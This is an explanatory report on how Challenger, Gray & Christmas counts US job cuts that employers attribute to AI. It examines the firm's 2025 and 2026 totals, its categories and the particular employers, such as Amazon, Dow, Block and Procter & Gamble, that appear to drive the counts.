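# The Challenger, Gray &amp; Christmas count of US job cuts attributed to AI in 2025

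## What did the report find?

US employers announced 1,206,374 job cuts in 2025 and gave artificial intelligence (AI) as the reason for 54,836 of them, or 4.5%, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026). The Chicago firm released the report, the year-end edition of its monthly tally, on 8 January 2026. The AI count is based on the reasons employers gave, and the firm does not independently measure what caused each cut.

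### The firm and its monthly tally

Challenger, Gray & Christmas is an outplacement firm, which employers pay to help dismissed workers find new jobs. Its founder, James E. Challenger, lost his job at a law firm in 1961. The firm says it began in 1966 and was the first of its kind in the United States. By 2019 it had 27 offices and more than 300 employees and was helping over 10,000 job seekers a year, according to its obituary of the founder, *James E. Challenger, Founder of Outplacement* (2019).

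In Fox Business' *Challenger Thrives in Challenging Economy*, John Challenger, the founder's son and then the firm's chief executive, told the columnist Al Lewis how the firm's layoff count became public. In January 1993, Sears had just announced 50,000 layoffs and IBM was about to announce the first in its history. Reporters wanted a figure for their stories, could not find one, and called the firm. It had been tracking layoff announcements for years because its business depended on them, which is presumably why its annual totals go back to 1989, four years before the report began.

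Challenger, Gray & Christmas sells services to employers making layoffs, and it also benefits when newspapers quote it about layoffs. John Challenger bristled at the idea that he does well when workers do badly, and compared it to accusing a hospital of welcoming the sick. The firm does have a commercial interest, but that is not evidence that it inflates its count, and the count is useful when official data are missing. When the government failed to publish a monthly jobs report on time, the Economic Policy Institute's *Without today's jobs report, next-best data indicate a weakening labor market* pointed readers to a dashboard of substitutes that included Challenger's data on announced job cuts. The institute, a Washington think tank, called such substitutes "clearly inferior" to the federal data.

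### What the firm counts

An announced job cut is a position that an employer says it plans to eliminate, whether or not it later dismisses anyone. Some of the workers counted take early retirement, as Challenger notes under its monthly totals, and others may stay for years. CME Group, the exchange operator, cautions users of its economic calendar that the tally does not separate near-term layoff plans from long-term ones. For example, Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, the firm's release for November 2026, cited Procter & Gamble's plan to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. EconoFact, a fact-checking publication on economics, notes more generally that announced cuts may differ from the layoffs that occur.

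Challenger also records a stated reason for each cut, based on what the employer says. An AI-attributed cut is an announced job cut that the firm files under "Artificial Intelligence". Such a cut means that software has replaced a worker only if the employer carries out the plan and its explanation is true, and the tally doesn't establish either condition.

The firm's year-end release is less precise than its tables. It describes AI as "responsible for" 54,836 announced layoff plans, but the figure counts job cuts for which AI was the stated reason, which may not be the actual cause. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report October 2025* (2025) distinguishes plans from jobs, reporting nearly 450 separate plans that month and a total of 153,074 cuts, an average of about 340 jobs per plan. At that average, about 160 plans would account for the whole AI count for 2025, and a few very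 large employers could account for it with far fewer.

### The totals for 2025

Announced cuts rose 58% from 761,358 in 2024 to their highest level since 2020, when the pandemic pushed the total to 2,304,755. The 2025 total is the seventh-highest since 1989 and one of nine above a million. The six higher years (2020, 2001, 2002, 2009, 2003 and 2008) all fell during a recession or its aftermath.

The ranking deserves some caution. The American labor force grew from about 146 million people in 2003 to around 170 million in 2025, according to EconoFact. The job cuts equaled 0.7% of the labor force in 2025 and 0.8% in 2003, when the number of cuts was only slightly higher. The early data also look less complete. Challenger's total for 1989 is just 111,285. Its total for 1992 is exactly 500,000, marked with an asterisk, and the third and fourth quarters of that year differ by a single job. At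 least the 1992 total looks like an estimate, and the low totals around it may reflect patchier tracking as well as fewer layoffs. None of this affects the comparison with 2024.

Most of the year's cuts came in the first and fourth quarters. Employers announced 497,052 in the first, including 275,240 in March, and 259,948 in the fourth, the highest fourth-quarter total since 2008. December's 35,553 cuts were the fewest in any month since July 2024, and Challenger led its release with that decline. The 1.17 million that appears in some news stories is the total through November. The firm also corrected its previous release, which had reported a 54% rise by comparing eleven months of 2025 with all of 2024. Compared with the same months of 2024, cuts through November rose 62%.

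Government accounts for the largest share of the increase. It led all sectors with 308,167 announced cuts, mostly federal, against 38,375 the year before, and 279,445 of them came in the first quarter. Without government, the national total still rose, but by 24%. The private industries with the most cuts were:

- technology, with 154,445, up 15%
- warehousing, with 95,317, up 317%
- retail, with 92,989, up 123%
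- services, a category that covers cleaning, staffing and outsourcing firms, with 74,796, up 68%

Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, attributed job cuts in technology both to the industry adopting AI faster than any other and to its overhiring during the previous decade. He linked cuts in services to clients, who tend to drop outside vendors before cutting their own staff. The firm listed automation, supply chains and changing consumer behavior as factors in warehousing cuts. These comments are about whole industries and are not part of the firm's count of job cuts by reason.

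Challenger assigned 303,778 job cuts to the District of Columbia, more than to any state. That total may well include federal jobs elsewhere in the country, because Challenger lists each cut under the location of either the layoff or the employer's headquarters, depending on which the announcement gives.

### Hiring plans

Challenger also counts the jobs that employers say they plan to fill. These hiring plans fell 34% in 2025, from 769,953 to 507,647, the lowest annual figure since 2010. Readers could easily take this drop, together with the 1.2 million job cuts, as a sign that companies no longer needed people.

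The fall in planned hiring came from seasonal jobs. Of the 507,647 planned hires, 372,520 were seasonal, including 250,000 announced by Amazon. The October report lists 660,150 planned seasonal hires for 2024, so seasonal plans fell by about 288,000, while total hiring plans fell by about 262,000. Planned hiring outside the holiday season therefore rose from roughly 110,000 to 135,000.

A handful of companies account for most of the seasonal drop. Target's announced seasonal jobs fell from 100,000 to 4,200. UPS, which announced 125,000 in 2024, has no entry for 2025, and neither does Macy's. A blank means that Challenger found no announcement, so UPS may still have hired for Christmas. Like the series on cuts, the hiring series tracks only what companies choose to make public.

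### The stated reasons

Challenger sorted the year's cuts into 28 categories, one of them for employers that gave no reason. The table shows the five largest categories, AI (sixth) and tariffs (fifteenth).

| Stated reason | Announced job cuts, 2025 | Share of total |
|---|---:|---:|
| DOGE actions | 293,753 | 24.4% |
| Market and economic conditions | 253,206 | 21.0% |
| Closing of a store, unit or department | 191,480 | 15.9% |
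| Restructuring | 133,611 | 11.1% |
| Cost-cutting | 81,392 | 6.7% |
| Artificial intelligence | 54,836 | 4.5% |
| Tariffs | 7,908 | 0.7% |
| All other reasons | 190,188 | 15.8% |
| **Total** | **1,206,374** | **100%** |

The Trump administration used DOGE, the Department of Government Efficiency, to shrink the federal workforce in 2025. The DOGE row covers federal employees and contractors. Another 20,976 cuts, included among the other reasons in the table, fall under "DOGE Downstream Impact", Challenger's label for cuts at private and nonprofit employers that lost federal money. The two categories make up more than a quarter of the year's total and have little to do with businesses adopting software. Without them, AI's share of cuts rises from 4.5% to about 6%, which is still small. Employers attributed more than four times as many cuts to economic conditions as to AI, and more than three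 times as many to closings.

The 28 categories add up to 1,206,374, so each cut is counted under only one reason. "Restructuring" and "cost-cutting" describe what a company is doing but not why. An employer that reorganizes a department around new software could truthfully give either reason, and its cuts would then be left out of the AI count. The AI count can also include cuts by companies that were short of money but preferred to cite technology. Challenger lists another 20,219 cuts separately under "Technological Update (possibly AI)", some of which may also be due to AI.

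Challenger introduced the AI category in 2023. Employers cited AI for 71,825 job cuts from then through the end of 2025, with only 16,989 of those in the first two years, so about three-quarters dated from 2025. The count alone cannot show whether this jump reflects a real change in how companies use AI or a change in what executives are willing to say in public.

Challenger has not revised its 2025 figures. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report June 2026* still listed 1,206,374 total cuts for 2025, and its *Challenger Report May 2026* still listed 54,836 attributed to AI. Employers attributed 87,714 cuts to AI in the first five months of 2026, already more than in all of 2025. That count reached 112,713 by the end of July, about 24% of all cuts announced in that period, as the journalist Kiernan Green reported in Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026).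 Overall job cuts fell, however. Blumenfeld put them at 692,510 for the first eleven months of 2026, 41% fewer than a year earlier.

The year-end report does not name the companies that cited AI. It does not mention Amazon, Microsoft or Salesforce, which press accounts have mentioned alongside the AI figure. Challenger lists cuts by industry and by reason in separate tables, so readers cannot tell from the report how many of the 154,445 technology cuts were attributed to AI, or which companies announced them.

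## How does Challenger count a job cut and decide that AI is the reason?

Challenger's researchers collect employers' announcements, add up the job cuts and assign each cut one reason. The firm has explained parts of this procedure in notes to its tables and in interviews, but its monthly reports don't include the full method or a list of the announcements behind the totals. A reader can work out some of the missing rules by tracing individual employers through the figures.

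### From announcement to table

In January 2026, the chemical manufacturer Dow announced that it was eliminating roughly 4,500 jobs as it stepped up its use of AI and automation, according to CBS News' *More companies are pointing to AI as they lay off employees*.

Challenger's research department finds plans for job cuts in public statements, government filings and other material, according to the trade publication CFO Dive. CME Group tells users of its calendar that the count comes from mass-layoff data held by state labor departments, which receive the WARN notices that US law requires of larger employers before a large layoff or closure. Statistical Ideas (2014), a blog whose author telephoned the firm to ask about its data, described a systematic gathering of company news. These accounts are compatible, since an employer may issue a press release and also file a notice about the same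 layoff. The firm then has to avoid counting that layoff twice, but it doesn't explain in its reports how it does so.

CME Group warns that Challenger's tally leaves out jobs eliminated in small batches over a longer period. The blog Statistical Ideas objected that the firm doesn't correct for the parts of the economy it misses. It also quoted someone at the firm as saying of hiring plans, "It's not a very comprehensive listing."

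Challenger counts all of an employer's announced cuts in the month of the announcement, even when the employer plans to spread them over several years. It counted Dow's cuts in January, for example. They made up most of the chemical industry's 4,701 cuts that month, as Blumenfeld noted in the January 2026 release, and gave the industry its highest monthly total in almost ten years.

Challenger, Gray & Christmas assigns job cuts to a company's headquarters when the announcement names no other location, according to its *Challenger Report June 2025* (2025). This can badly distort the state figures. When UPS, which is based in Georgia, announced 30,000 cuts in January 2026, the state's total came to 31,415, compared with 267 a year earlier. No other state reached 20,000, so the firm seems to have assigned nearly all of the UPS cuts to Georgia, even though the company delivers parcels nationwide.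 The firm acknowledges the same problem with the District of Columbia's total, noting that many of the federal cuts occurred in other cities.

Challenger seems to look for AI in the announcement of the cut itself, and a chief executive's general forecast about AI does not seem to be enough. In January, UPS linked its cuts to the end of its business with Amazon, and Challenger recorded 30,784 cuts under "Contract Loss". It recorded 7,624 under "Artificial Intelligence", and Dow presumably accounts for more than half of them. Amazon announced 16,000 cuts that month, too many to fit in the AI total. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had predicted that AI would reduce the company's office workforce, but Amazon's memo on the January cuts did not explicitly mention AI. Andy Challenger thought those cuts had more to do with overhiring and layers of management. Blumenfeld also referred to employers'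 announcements in the May 2026 release, saying that most of that month's cuts at financial technology companies "cited AI in their announcements".

### Plans, ranges and jobs abroad

Many announcements do not contain a single, final number. In November 2025, HP said it expected to cut 4,000 to 6,000 jobs globally as part of an effort to raise productivity with AI. Challenger's AI count grew by 6,280 that month, so it could include either figure. If it does include HP's cuts, using one end of the range instead of the other changed the month's AI count by as much as 2,000, or almost a third. The reports do not explain how the firm counts ranges, or how it converts a percentage into a number of jobs, which it may have had to do for the Procter & Gamble plan.

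HP's figure covers workers in every country, which raises another difficulty. Challenger says it counts job cuts by "U.S.-based employers", which is not the same as cuts to jobs in the United States. In Blumenfeld's year-end tables, the figures for the states and the District of Columbia add up to exactly the total of 1,206,374, so there is no separate row for jobs abroad. Either the firm removes foreign jobs before counting or it files them under an American headquarters. Dow's case suggests the second, because the company operates worldwide and the chemical industry's total for January is only slightly larger than Dow's full cut of roughly 4,500 jobs. This is only one case, but it is a reason not to read 54,836 as a count of American workers.

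Early retirements are also hard to identify in the tally. Challenger lists "Voluntary Severance/Buyouts" as a separate reason, but attributes only 1,295 cuts to it for 2025, and may well count early retirements offered during a reorganization under "Restructuring" instead. CME Group adds that the tally does not distinguish layoffs from attrition, in which jobs disappear because employers don't replace people who leave.

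Challenger does not appear to subtract planned cuts that don't go ahead. By June 2025 it had counted 288,628 government cuts and described many of them as "in legal limbo". Yet its year-end report gave the same totals for each of the first six months of 2025 as its June report. Courts and agencies may have reversed few of the cuts, but Challenger does not say in the reports whether it checks.

New hiring does not reduce the count. In January 2024, the asset manager BlackRock said it would dismiss about 600 people but still expected to end the year with a larger staff. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in December 2023 that it would freeze hiring because tools such as ChatGPT had shortened some tasks (both examples are from Constantz, 2024, *Over 4,000 workers have lost their jobs to AI since May*). A tally of announced job cuts would include BlackRock's 600 and miss Klarna's freeze,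 even though only Klarna was planning for fewer people because of AI.

### The AI category

Challenger first gave AI as a reason for job cuts in its report for May 2023, when it attributed 3,900 of that month's about 80,000 cuts to AI, according to Shin (2023), in *The A.I. job culling has already begun*. By February 2024 the running total was only a little over 4,600, so most of it still came from May 2023.

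The reports do not define the category, but Constantz came close to defining it when describing the firm's early figures. The total included cuts that employers made because AI replaced tasks and cuts they made to free up resources for hiring people with AI experience. A company that made the second kind of cut might employ just as many people afterward.

Challenger's AI count is also narrower than what people usually mean by "AI layoffs". CBS News lists the software company Workday and the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike among employers with AI-related cuts. Workday announced about 1,750 cuts in February 2025, and its chief executive, Carl Eschenbach, cited AI in the announcement. CrowdStrike had announced about 500 by the end of June. Yet the table of reasons in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report May 2025* (2025) has no AI row for the first five months of the year, and the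 count at the end of June was 75, too small to include either company's cuts.

Eschenbach's wording may explain the omission. He presented growing demand for AI as an opportunity that required changes at Workday, and did not say that software had taken over anyone's work. Or Challenger may have filed the announcement under "Restructuring", the term Workday used. Someone at Challenger has to choose a reason for each announcement, but the firm has not published how that person chooses when an employer gives several, or said whether it ever divides one employer's cuts between two reasons.

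### "Technological Update (possibly AI)"

Challenger lists cuts attributed to technological updates, 20,219 of them in 2025, separately from AI cuts. In the text of its June 2025 report, however, it described 75 AI cuts as part of 20,000 attributed to technological updates, and CFO Dive repeated this. The table in the same report lists the two categories in separate rows, and the reasons add up to the half-year total only if both rows are counted. A month later, in *Summer Lull Ends* (2025), the firm described the AI cuts as "another" 10,375 on top of those for technological updates.

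It is therefore legitimate to add them:

54,836 + 20,219 = 75,055

The sum is 6.2% of all cuts announced in 2025, compared with 4.5% for AI alone. It includes every cut that Challenger labeled as AI or possibly AI, but it would be a poor estimate of the true number of AI cuts, partly because of how Challenger arrived at the 20,219.

Almost all of the 2025 cuts under "Technological Update (possibly AI)" entered the table at once. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *April 2025 Job Cuts Plunge* (2025) attributed 67,627 cuts to restructuring in the first four months of the year. The firm recorded another 14,388 for May, which should have brought the total to 82,015, but the May report gives 62,015, exactly 20,000 fewer. The same report lists 20,000 technological update cuts for the year to date but none for May itself. The firm most likely moved 20,000 cuts from one category to the other. It did not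 announce the change, name the employer or employers, or explain why it made the change. It added only 219 cuts to the category during the rest of the year.

Andy Challenger told CFO Dive in the summer of 2025 that companies were using the term "technological update" more often than in the previous decade, and that he suspected it concealed some AI cuts. He may be right about the term, but a number as round as 20,000 looks like one very large announcement, or perhaps two, rather than many employers avoiding the word AI. If the firm classified that announcement wrongly, the "technological update" category for 2025 is nearly empty and the combined share falls back to about 4.6%.

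### What "restructuring" could hide

The transfer also shows how easily a cut connected with technology can be counted under another heading. The firm had listed those 20,000 cuts as restructuring, and if it had not moved them, they would have made up almost a quarter of that category through May. Restructuring still accounted for 133,611 cuts at the end of the year, and nobody outside the firm knows how many of them involved AI. If one in ten did, the AI count would rise by 13,361 to 68,197, or 5.7% of all cuts. The AI count would double if about 41% of restructuring cuts involved AI. Even if all of them did, the AI, technological-update and restructuring categories together would make up 17% of the year's cuts.

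Andy Challenger told Constantz in early 2024 that the AI count was too low. It was "certainly undercounting", he said, because any company that mentioned AI in a layoff got headlines for about a month, and most preferred to avoid them. Johnny Taylor, who runs the Society for Human Resource Management, a professional association, pointed to IBM, which drew heavy criticism after its chief executive spoke in 2023 of pausing hiring for jobs that AI might soon do. Taylor said other employers had concluded that they should reduce headcount without announcing it. This is plausible, but the evidence is what two people who talk to employers say about employers' motives, and neither offered a count of the hidden cuts.

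The incentive may since have reversed. In the January 2026 release, Andy Challenger said of AI that the market "appears to be rewarding companies that mention it". If so, some employers now have a reason to cite AI where it played little part, while others may still not disclose its role. Overcounting and undercounting could partly cancel out, but there is no reason to expect them to be equal, or to stay constant from year to year.

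### Five things "because of AI" can mean

Even an honest announcement can leave the role of AI unclear, since an employer that says it cut jobs "because of AI" may be describing any of five situations.

In the most familiar case, software already does the work that the dismissed employees used to do. Block, the financial technology company run by Jack Dorsey, came close to claiming this in February 2026, when it announced that it would shrink from around 10,000 employees to 6,000. Dorsey told shareholders that a much smaller team using the company's own tools could "do more and do it better". It can be hard to tell whether a company is making this claim. In early 2024 Carol Tomé, the chief executive of UPS, said that new technologies including AI had helped make possible the largest layoffs in the company's history, for instance by letting salespeople prepare proposals without asking pricing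 experts. A spokesperson later said that AI was not replacing workers.

An employer may instead expect AI to take over the work later. HP's plan partly fits this description because the company tied the cuts to productivity gains it was still pursuing. In November 2026, Andy Challenger said consumer-goods makers and insurers were connecting AI and automation to "long-term plans for how the work gets done", according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), a reprint from The Hill. Such expectations can prove wrong. Klarna, which had been confident in 2023, later slowed its AI-driven job cuts after deciding it had gone too far, according to CFO Dive. Challenger counts a cut when the employer announces it, before anyone can know whether the software will work.

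In other cases the company moves money from wages to AI, whether or not the software can do the lost jobs. The money may pay for data centers or specialists. Andy Challenger said of technology companies in April 2026 that, whether or not AI was replacing individual jobs, "the money for those roles is" (investingLive, 2026). When Pinterest announced in January 2026 that it would cut 15% of its workforce, a spokesperson said that its strategy included "hiring AI-proficient talent", so some of the payroll would go to different people.

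AI can also take away a company's customers. Chegg, an online homework-help business, said in October 2025 that it was eliminating 45% of its workforce, citing the "new realities of AI" and reduced traffic from Google. Students can ask a chatbot instead of paying Chegg. The employees lost their jobs because demand for the company's service had fallen, which could have happened even if Chegg had never used AI itself. AI is arguably a real cause of these losses, perhaps a clearer one than in many cases of supposed automation. But Chegg did not replace its workers with software, so the cuts are weak evidence of how well AI performs inside a company.

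Finally, employers may cite AI for cuts that have none of these links to the technology. Critics call this AI washing. Lisa Simon, chief economist at Revelio Labs, a labor-market data company, told CBS News that employers wanted to get rid of departments they no longer needed and that AI was for now "a little bit of a front and an excuse". Her suspicion was about employers in general and does not show that any particular announcement was false.

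Challenger cannot separate these cases within its single AI category because employers' announcements contain little more than a headcount and an explanation. To confirm that software replaced the employees, someone would have to look inside the company and see whether it handles their work after they have gone. If the employer expects to replace them later, that person would have to check again in a year or two. A shift of money would show up in budgets, and a loss of customers in sales. It is even harder to tell whether AI is only a label for the cuts, because that requires knowing whether the employer would have made the same cuts without AI.

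Many announcements also fit more than one description. Dow cited both AI and automation, and Chegg cited both AI and Google. An employer can lose customers to AI, spend its remaining money on AI tools and hope those tools will eventually do the work of the people it dismisses. Challenger would record all of that employer's cuts as a single number, under one reason chosen by its researchers.

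## Which months, industries and employers make up the AI count?

US employers cited AI for 214,218 job cuts from 2023 to November 2026, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). Two-thirds of those cuts came in the first eleven months of 2026. The count has risen every year, but one or two months account for much of each year's total, and a single employer often seems to account for much of the total in those months.

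| Year | AI-attributed cuts | All announced cuts | AI's share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2023 | 4,247 | 721,677 | 0.6% |
| 2024 | 12,742 | 761,358 | 1.7% |
| 2025 | 54,836 | 1,206,374 | 4.5% |
| 2026, to November | 142,393 | 692,510 | 20.6% |

Challenger attributed 16,989 job cuts to AI in 2023 and 2024 combined and 12,742 in 2024 alone, which leaves 4,247 for 2023. Of those, 3,900 came in May. In August 2024, employers attributed 5,943 cuts to AI, almost half the year's AI total, and another 9,518 to other technology, according to CME Group (2024).

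The four rows add up to 214,218, but the firm's running total has not always matched its annual figures. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report March 2026* (2026) put the total since 2023 at 107,094, but the annual figures added up to 99,470. The difference of 7,624 equals the AI count for January 2026, so the firm seems to have counted January twice. Its running total for June is correct again.

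### The second half of 2025

Employers cited AI for no cuts in the first five months of 2025. Nearly all of the annual figure comes from July, September, October and November. The table covers June 2025 to November 2026. Its AI counts for July and September 2025 and for February and September 2026 are calculated from the firm's running totals.

| Month | AI-attributed cuts | All announced cuts | AI's share |
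|---|---:|---:|---:|
| June 2025 | 75 | 47,999 | 0.2% |
| July | 10,300 | 62,075 | 16.6% |
| August | 0 | 85,979 | 0.0% |
| September | 7,000 | 54,064 | 12.9% |
| October | 31,039 | 153,074 | 20.3% |
| November | 6,280 | 71,321 | 8.8% |
| December | 142 | 35,553 | 0.4% |
| January 2026 | 7,624 | 108,435 | 7.0% |
| February | 4,680 | 48,307 | 9.7% |
| March | 15,341 | 60,620 | 25.3% |
| April | 21,490 | 83,387 | 25.8% |
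| May | 38,579 | 97,006 | 39.8% |
| June | 14,029 | 45,849 | 30.6% |
| July | 10,970 | 33,429 | 32.8% |
| August | 3,462 | 52,881 | 6.5% |
| September | 3,961 | 43,281 | 9.2% |
| October | 1,265 | 43,994 | 2.9% |
| November | 20,992 | 75,321 | 27.9% |

October 2025 accounts for 57% of the year's AI cuts. Without that month, the count would still have nearly doubled from 2024, to 23,797, but the increase would have been much smaller.

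Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report August 2025* (2025) recorded no AI cuts for August. The count was 10,300 in July and 7,000 in September. Large announcements made at irregular intervals are more likely to produce a gap like that than a steady stream of small employers replacing staff with software.

The totals for September and October also suggest that both months probably consist mostly of a few big layoffs, since companies tend to announce big layoffs in round numbers and small ones to the last job. September's count is exactly 7,000. October's is 31,039, but Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report July 2026* (2026) mentions that it includes 39 cuts at a telehealth provider in California, the only cuts in health care that the firm had ever attributed to AI. Without them, October's count is exactly 31,000.

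Technology companies accounted for about 51,000 of the year's AI cuts, or 93%, according to CBS News. That leaves roughly 3,800 for all other industries combined. At least 1,361 of those came in September, when employers attributed 7,000 cuts to AI but technology companies announced only 5,639 cuts of any kind. Challenger's count for 2025 therefore consists mainly of cuts that technology companies attributed to AI between July and November.

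### Does the October count rest on Amazon?

Amazon confirmed 14,000 job cuts in October 2025, while John Challenger spoke of "potentially 30,000". If his firm attributed the cuts to AI, Amazon would make up 26% of the year's AI count at 14,000 cuts and 55% at 30,000.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) listed Amazon among the companies whose layoffs were in the October data. Challenger's report for that month mentions Amazon only in a table of seasonal hiring and doesn't give the size of Amazon's job cuts or the reason recorded for them. The report's other tables narrow down the possibilities.

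Challenger treats Amazon as a technology company. In the same report, it placed 250,466 of October's planned hires under technology, which must include the 250,000 seasonal jobs Amazon had announced. It also counted Amazon's January 2026 cuts under technology. Amazon's October cuts should therefore be included in October's technology total of 33,281.

Most of October's technology cuts must have been attributed to AI. If CBS News is right that only about 3,800 AI cuts in all of 2025 fell outside technology, then at least about 27,200 of October's 31,039 AI cuts were in technology, even if all 3,800 came that month. At most about 6,100 technology cuts that month could then have had another stated reason. Amazon's cuts exceed that whether they are counted as 14,000 or 30,000. So Challenger must have filed most of them under AI, and probably all of them, since it usually seems to give each employer's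 announcement a single reason. This is an inference from published totals, and the firm has not stated it in its reports.

The evidence on the size of the entry is weaker, but it favors 30,000. If Challenger entered 14,000, other technology companies announced 19,281 cuts in October, more than three times the whole sector's September total, and blamed AI for at least 13,000 of them. Layoffs that large should be easy to identify, but none of the employers known to have cited AI that autumn comes close to that number. If Challenger entered 30,000, the rest of the sector announced 3,281 cuts, which is low for technology but not implausible.

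The state totals show a similar pattern. Washington, where Amazon has its headquarters, had 40,108 announced cuts in October, compared with an average of about 4,200 a month from January to September. Subtracting 14,000 cuts for Amazon leaves 26,000, and subtracting 30,000 leaves 10,000. Even the smaller remainder is more than double the usual monthly figure, so Amazon alone does not explain the increase. At least 6,800 of Washington's cuts must have come from outside technology, because the state's total exceeds the national total for that sector.

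If the October entry for Amazon was 30,000, Challenger would have counted 16,000 jobs twice, first in October when the cuts were only expected and again in January 2026 when Amazon confirmed them. The January announcement brought Amazon's two rounds to exactly 30,000. Blumenfeld counted the 16,000 as new cuts that month, and Challenger did not lower its total for 2025. Replacing 30,000 with 14,000 would reduce the AI count for 2025 from 54,836 to 38,836 and its share of all cuts from 4.5% to 3.3%.

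Challenger also counted Amazon's October cuts under AI but not its January cuts. Amazon's own explanation may support one classification better than the other, but the AI count alone shows a huge layoff at the company in October and nothing three months later.

If Challenger included HP's 4,000 to 6,000 planned cuts, they would also make up most of November's AI count. Together, the two companies would account for between a third and two-thirds of the AI count for the year.

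### The employers behind the 2026 count

A few employers account for much of the growth in early 2026. Dow announced cuts in January, and Block announced in February that it would shrink by about 4,000 people. Challenger recorded 4,680 AI cuts nationwide that month. Block is a financial technology company, but Challenger's separate row for that industry shows only 110 cuts in February, so Challenger presumably counted Block under technology.

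The AI count more than tripled in March, to 15,341, probably mainly because of Dell. Challenger wrote that a workforce reduction at the computer maker made up most of the 18,720 technology cuts that month, which would put Dell above 9,300. Only two reasons, AI and closings, had that many cuts in March, and Dell was not shutting down. Challenger took the reduction from Dell's annual filing, so this case is less direct than Block's. Andy Challenger thought software was replacing people in parts of the technology industry, where it could take over coding, while companies elsewhere were still testing what it could do.

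Employers then cited AI for 21,490 cuts in April, by far the most common reason that month according to CME Group (2026), and for 38,579 in May. The May figure is the highest on record and made up 40% of all cuts announced that month. It exceeded the technology industry's total of 38,242, so at least 337 AI cuts came from other industries. Many of those were in financial technology, which had 5,731 cuts in May and only 672 in the previous four months. Blumenfeld did not name the companies responsible for the record. The Chinese financial news site 中财网, in *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), lists Snap and Atlassian beside Block among the technology companies that announced large AI layoffs during the year, but gives no dates.

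In July, AI was the leading reason for job cuts for the fifth month in a row, and Challenger used two employers to show how it decides which cuts to attribute to AI. The payments company Visa announced a 7% reduction and attributed it to an efficiency effort in which AI would reshape work, so Challenger counted the cuts under AI. Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, eliminated 12 nursing positions after adopting software from Datavant. The nurses' union said AI was replacing its members. Hospital leaders called that misleading, and the hospital did not make clear which product it was using.

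Challenger put the 12 positions under "Technological Update (possibly AI)", a label it says it uses when an employer gives new technology as the main reason for a layoff and alludes to AI without tying the cuts directly to it. In practice, Challenger gives the employer's wording more weight than the union's. It counts Visa's cuts as AI because the company expected AI to change its work, but it doesn't count Montefiore's, even though the software was already in place and the nurses' positions were gone.

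Those 12 positions were also the only ones under that label in the first seven months of 2026, perhaps because employers were by then openly citing AI.

The count then fell sharply. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report August 2026* (2026) recorded 3,462 AI cuts, the fewest since December 2025, and AI dropped to fourth place among the reasons employers gave for cuts. From August to October, employers cited it for only about 8,700 cuts, less than a quarter of what they had announced in May alone. Several of the largest technology employers had already announced their cuts for the year, which may be enough to explain the drop. The figures give no sign that companies had stopped using AI.

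November's 20,992 AI cuts came from different industries. Andy Challenger said the difference was "who is citing it". Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts for all reasons, the most of any industry, and insurers announced 5,711, their highest monthly total on record. *Human Resources Director* identifies Procter & Gamble and the insurer Allstate as employers that named AI among their reasons.

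Two companies may account for nearly all of that change. Procter & Gamble is based in Ohio, where announced cuts rose from 1,380 in November 2025 to 15,790, according to Blumenfeld. Allstate is based in Illinois, where they rose from 2,058 to 7,160. The two increases total 19,512, close to the month's AI count of 20,992. Other employers in both states surely contributed to the increases, so we can't derive an exact figure for either company, but the two announcements plausibly make up most of the AI count.

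Procter & Gamble's entry is also the least certain kind, because its target for 2030 is a range, a 20% to 30% reduction in its product-supply workforce. The upper end would mean 50% more job cuts than the lower end. Challenger says only that it "records the announced figure" when an employer gives a range or a plan lasting several years.

The company had also cut jobs earlier in the year. *US Job Cuts Rise in August* (Taborda, 2026) reported that Procter & Gamble and Estée Lauder drove the 10,057 consumer products cuts announced in August. Employers in all industries attributed only 3,462 cuts to AI that month, so they gave other reasons for at least roughly two-thirds of the consumer products cuts. The industry entered the AI count three months later, with one new announcement.

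Employers in other industries, such as Dow in chemicals and Visa in payments, had also attributed job cuts to AI before November. Some of the AI cuts in September 2025 must have come from outside technology. November would look like the start of a trend in consumer products or insurance only if several more employers in those industries cited AI.

### More AI cuts, fewer cuts overall

AI's share of announced cuts can rise while the number of AI cuts falls. In April 2026 employers attributed 21,490 cuts to AI, 26% of the total. In July they attributed about half as many, 10,970, but their share was 33% because July had the fewest total cuts of any month in two years.

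Changes in total cuts also affect the annual comparison of AI's share. From January to November, AI cuts rose 160%, from 54,694 in 2025 to 142,393 in 2026, while all announced cuts fell 41%. AI's share therefore grew more than fourfold, from 4.7% to 20.6%. Had employers announced as many total cuts in 2026 as in 2025, the 142,393 AI cuts would have been about 12% of the total.

All of the growth from 2025 to 2026 came before August. Employers cited AI for 112,713 cuts in the first seven months of 2026, nearly eleven times as many as in the same months of 2025. From August to November they cited it for 29,680, a third fewer than the 44,319 a year earlier, when cuts at Amazon swelled the count.

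Government employers account for more than half of the fall in the total. Their announced cuts dropped from about 308,000 to 23,794 after the DOGE cuts ended. Without government, the total fell by a little over 22%. AI's share of these non-government cuts still rose, from about 6% to 21%, assuming that government employers attributed none of their cuts to AI.

Comparing 2026 with 2024 leaves out the DOGE cuts. Employers announced 722,566 cuts in the first eleven months of 2024, according to Blumenfeld, and 692,510 in the same months of 2026, or 4% fewer. AI cuts, however, rose from 12,742 in all of 2024 to 142,393. Cuts for all other reasons must have fallen by about 160,000, more than offsetting the increase in AI cuts.

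AI may have led employers to cut jobs they would otherwise have kept, in a year when other pressures on them happened to ease. Or employers may have started to cite AI for layoffs they would once have called restructuring or cost-cutting. Andy Challenger's remark in July that companies' messaging about AI had "swung from hedging to aggressively citing it" supports the second explanation, at least in part.

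The technology industry's totals also suggest that the reasons companies gave for layoffs changed more than the number of layoffs did. Technology companies announced 24,914 more cuts in the first eleven months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025, while the AI count for all industries rose by 87,699. Even if every additional technology cut was attributed to AI, about 62,800 of the added AI cuts either came from other industries or replaced technology cuts that had carried a different reason the year before. In July, when the count had already reached 112,713, Andy Challenger said that AI-related cutting had been "limited outside of the Tech sector". Much of those 62,800 cuts was therefore probably in technology, where companies were cutting somewhat more jobs than in 2025 and attributing far more of them to AI.

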